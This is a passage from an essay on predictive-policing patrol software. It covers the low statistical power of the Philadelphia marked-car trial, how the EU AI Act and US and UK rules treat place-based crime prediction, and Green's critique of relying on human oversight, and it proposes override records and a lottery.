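### The power problem in Philadelphia

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated it for the property-crime phase of the Philadelphia trial. At least one property crime occurred in the three boxes on 3.3 per cent of shifts in the control districts and 1.3 per cent in the districts with a marked car, a 60 per cent reduction. The trial's better-known figure of 31 per cent is smaller and also counted crime in the surrounding squares. The power to detect the 60 per cent reduction was about 14 per cent, so even if marked cars did cut crime by that much, the trial would have missed the effect about six times out of seven.

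The small number of districts was a problem, as well as the rarity of crime. Each group had five districts for 90 days, or 450 shifts. If those shifts had been independent, the same test would have had a power of a little over 60 per cent. But the researchers assigned whole districts to each condition, and districts differ in crime for reasons unrelated to patrol cars. A longer trial would have given more precise measurements of the same five districts in each group, but it would not have added any new ones.

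The title refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which took up so much police time that the property phase could not continue. Taylor and Ratcliffe estimate that doubling the phase to 180 days would have raised its statistical power only from 13.7 to 13.9 per cent. Putting 15 districts instead of 5 in the marked-car group would have raised it to 24 per cent. With 23 districts in each group, as if Philadelphia covered as much ground as London, power would have reached about a third. A second method, which simulated trials from the actual daily data, gave higher figures, but none of these three designs had adequate power.

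Making the patrol areas 15 times as large was the only single change that worked under both methods, and it gave a power of 85 per cent by the standard calculation. This assumes that crime rises in proportion to the area and that one car remains as effective across all of it. Both assumptions are generous, as Taylor and Ratcliffe partly acknowledge. A square 15 times the size would be nearly 600 metres a side. Researchers would get a clearer result, but the software would be recommending a neighbourhood instead of a block, and many officers already know which neighbourhoods have the most crime.

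The override lottery avoids the main weakness of the Philadelphia design because it assigns each request separately, so the same districts and officers end up in both groups. The figure of 1,860 still depends on the shifts being independent. If 40 requests concern the same garage block, they provide much less information than 40 requests about different places, and the department will need more requests.

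### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. These rules would suit patrol recommendations well, but they probably don't apply to them.

The police uses that the Act lists as high-risk concern people, such as assessing whether someone will offend or become a victim, or profiling suspects. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the risk-assessment and profiling categories "do not cover the analysis or mapping of locations". They give predictive crime mapping as an example of a system outside the profiling category, provided it does not profile individuals. The Commission published this draft in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification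 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The Act also bans crime prediction, but only when it assesses a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, the ban does not cover predictions about places unless the location data are used to profile a person.

A patrol system could cross that line even if its map stayed the same. The Dutch intelligence officer who added a suspect to a nuisance forecast searched the databases by hand. If the software had scored local residents and picked the suspect, it would have been assessing a person, and the high-risk rules or even the ban might have applied. Models that use data on where known offenders live are also less clearly exempt than models that use only past crimes, because the European Commission excludes mass-event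 forecasts on the grounds that they use geographical and non-personal data.

The oversight duties have not started, even for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start for the listed police uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes a separate rule for systems that public authorities use.

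As of December 2026, the AI Act does not appear to require a European police force to let officers override a predictive patrol recommendation, or to record overrides. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to what officers do in the recommended area.

### American and British rules

Federal policy in the United States has moved away from the subject. The National Academies held their 2024 workshop in response to two of President Biden's executive orders, one on accountable policing and one on artificial intelligence. President Trump revoked both orders in January 2025. At the workshop, Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, said the field needed better guidance on what police should do in predicted hot spots. She warned that without it, police might just increase enforcement, harming both community trust and public safety.

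That leaves most of the rules to states, cities and departments. New Orleans and Oakland banned the software itself, so their bans did not need a procedure for declining its advice. La Vigne pointed out that police would still use data to allocate officers without predictive algorithms. Even in a city with a ban, a sergeant may use a crime map that officers disagree with.

British forces are outside the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant on artificial intelligence, which commits forces to general principles such as transparency, explainability and accountability. A force could cite those principles to support keeping a record of overrides, but they do not specify such a record. The British data protection regulator was more specific about human review in 2020 guidance that Green quotes. It said that human input must be "meaningful", and that a decision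 still counts as automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it. But that guidance concerns decisions that significantly affect an individual, and sending a car to a street rarely does.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks that rules like Article 14 can do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict only "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 ask for meaningful human input. Restrictions on solely automated decisions hardly affect patrol software, because an officer is always involved. Policies that emphasise discretion rely on people to override well, and most of the evidence suggests that they do not. Policies that ask for meaningful input never define "meaningful", and the measures usually meant to achieve it, such as explanations, have mostly failed to help people spot errors.

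Green argues that human oversight is a weak safeguard, and that promising it also brings into use tools that would otherwise have faced more scrutiny. Officials who might have rejected an algorithm as inaccurate or unfair adopt it because the promise reassures them. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it changes decisions, and it then needs to be good enough to do so.

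He also thinks the task itself is badly designed. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

This last point is a strong argument against relying on an officer's general sense that a box is wrong, but a much weaker one against relying on a fact that somebody can check, as the Allegheny hotline staff could. An override record can separate these facts from hunches, so that the force can use the facts officers report and test whether their hunches are right.

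Patrol also differs from cases where people defer too much to a system. Green cites a London trial of live facial recognition in which police judged the system's matches correct at three times the true rate. Patrol officers more often ignore the boxes the model assigns them, but this gives no more assurance than deferring would that somebody is catching the model's errors.

The European Commission says that, under European law, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to be involved. But it also reads the law as leaving place-based software outside that category, so the rule offers little protection on the streets that patrol software selects.

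The best reply to Green may be that officers will decide where to drive under any policy, so a department without override rules gets the same decisions with no record of them. Green does not want to abandon human judgement, and he accepts that better training and design might improve it. He proposes that an agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and that the public review and approve the justification before the agency uses the tool.

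The override record and the lottery could supply that evidence for patrol software, but a department cannot collect override data until officers have used the system. A council could therefore approve a fixed-length trial, with silent forecasts first and the lottery afterwards, and require a second vote before the department signs a longer contract.
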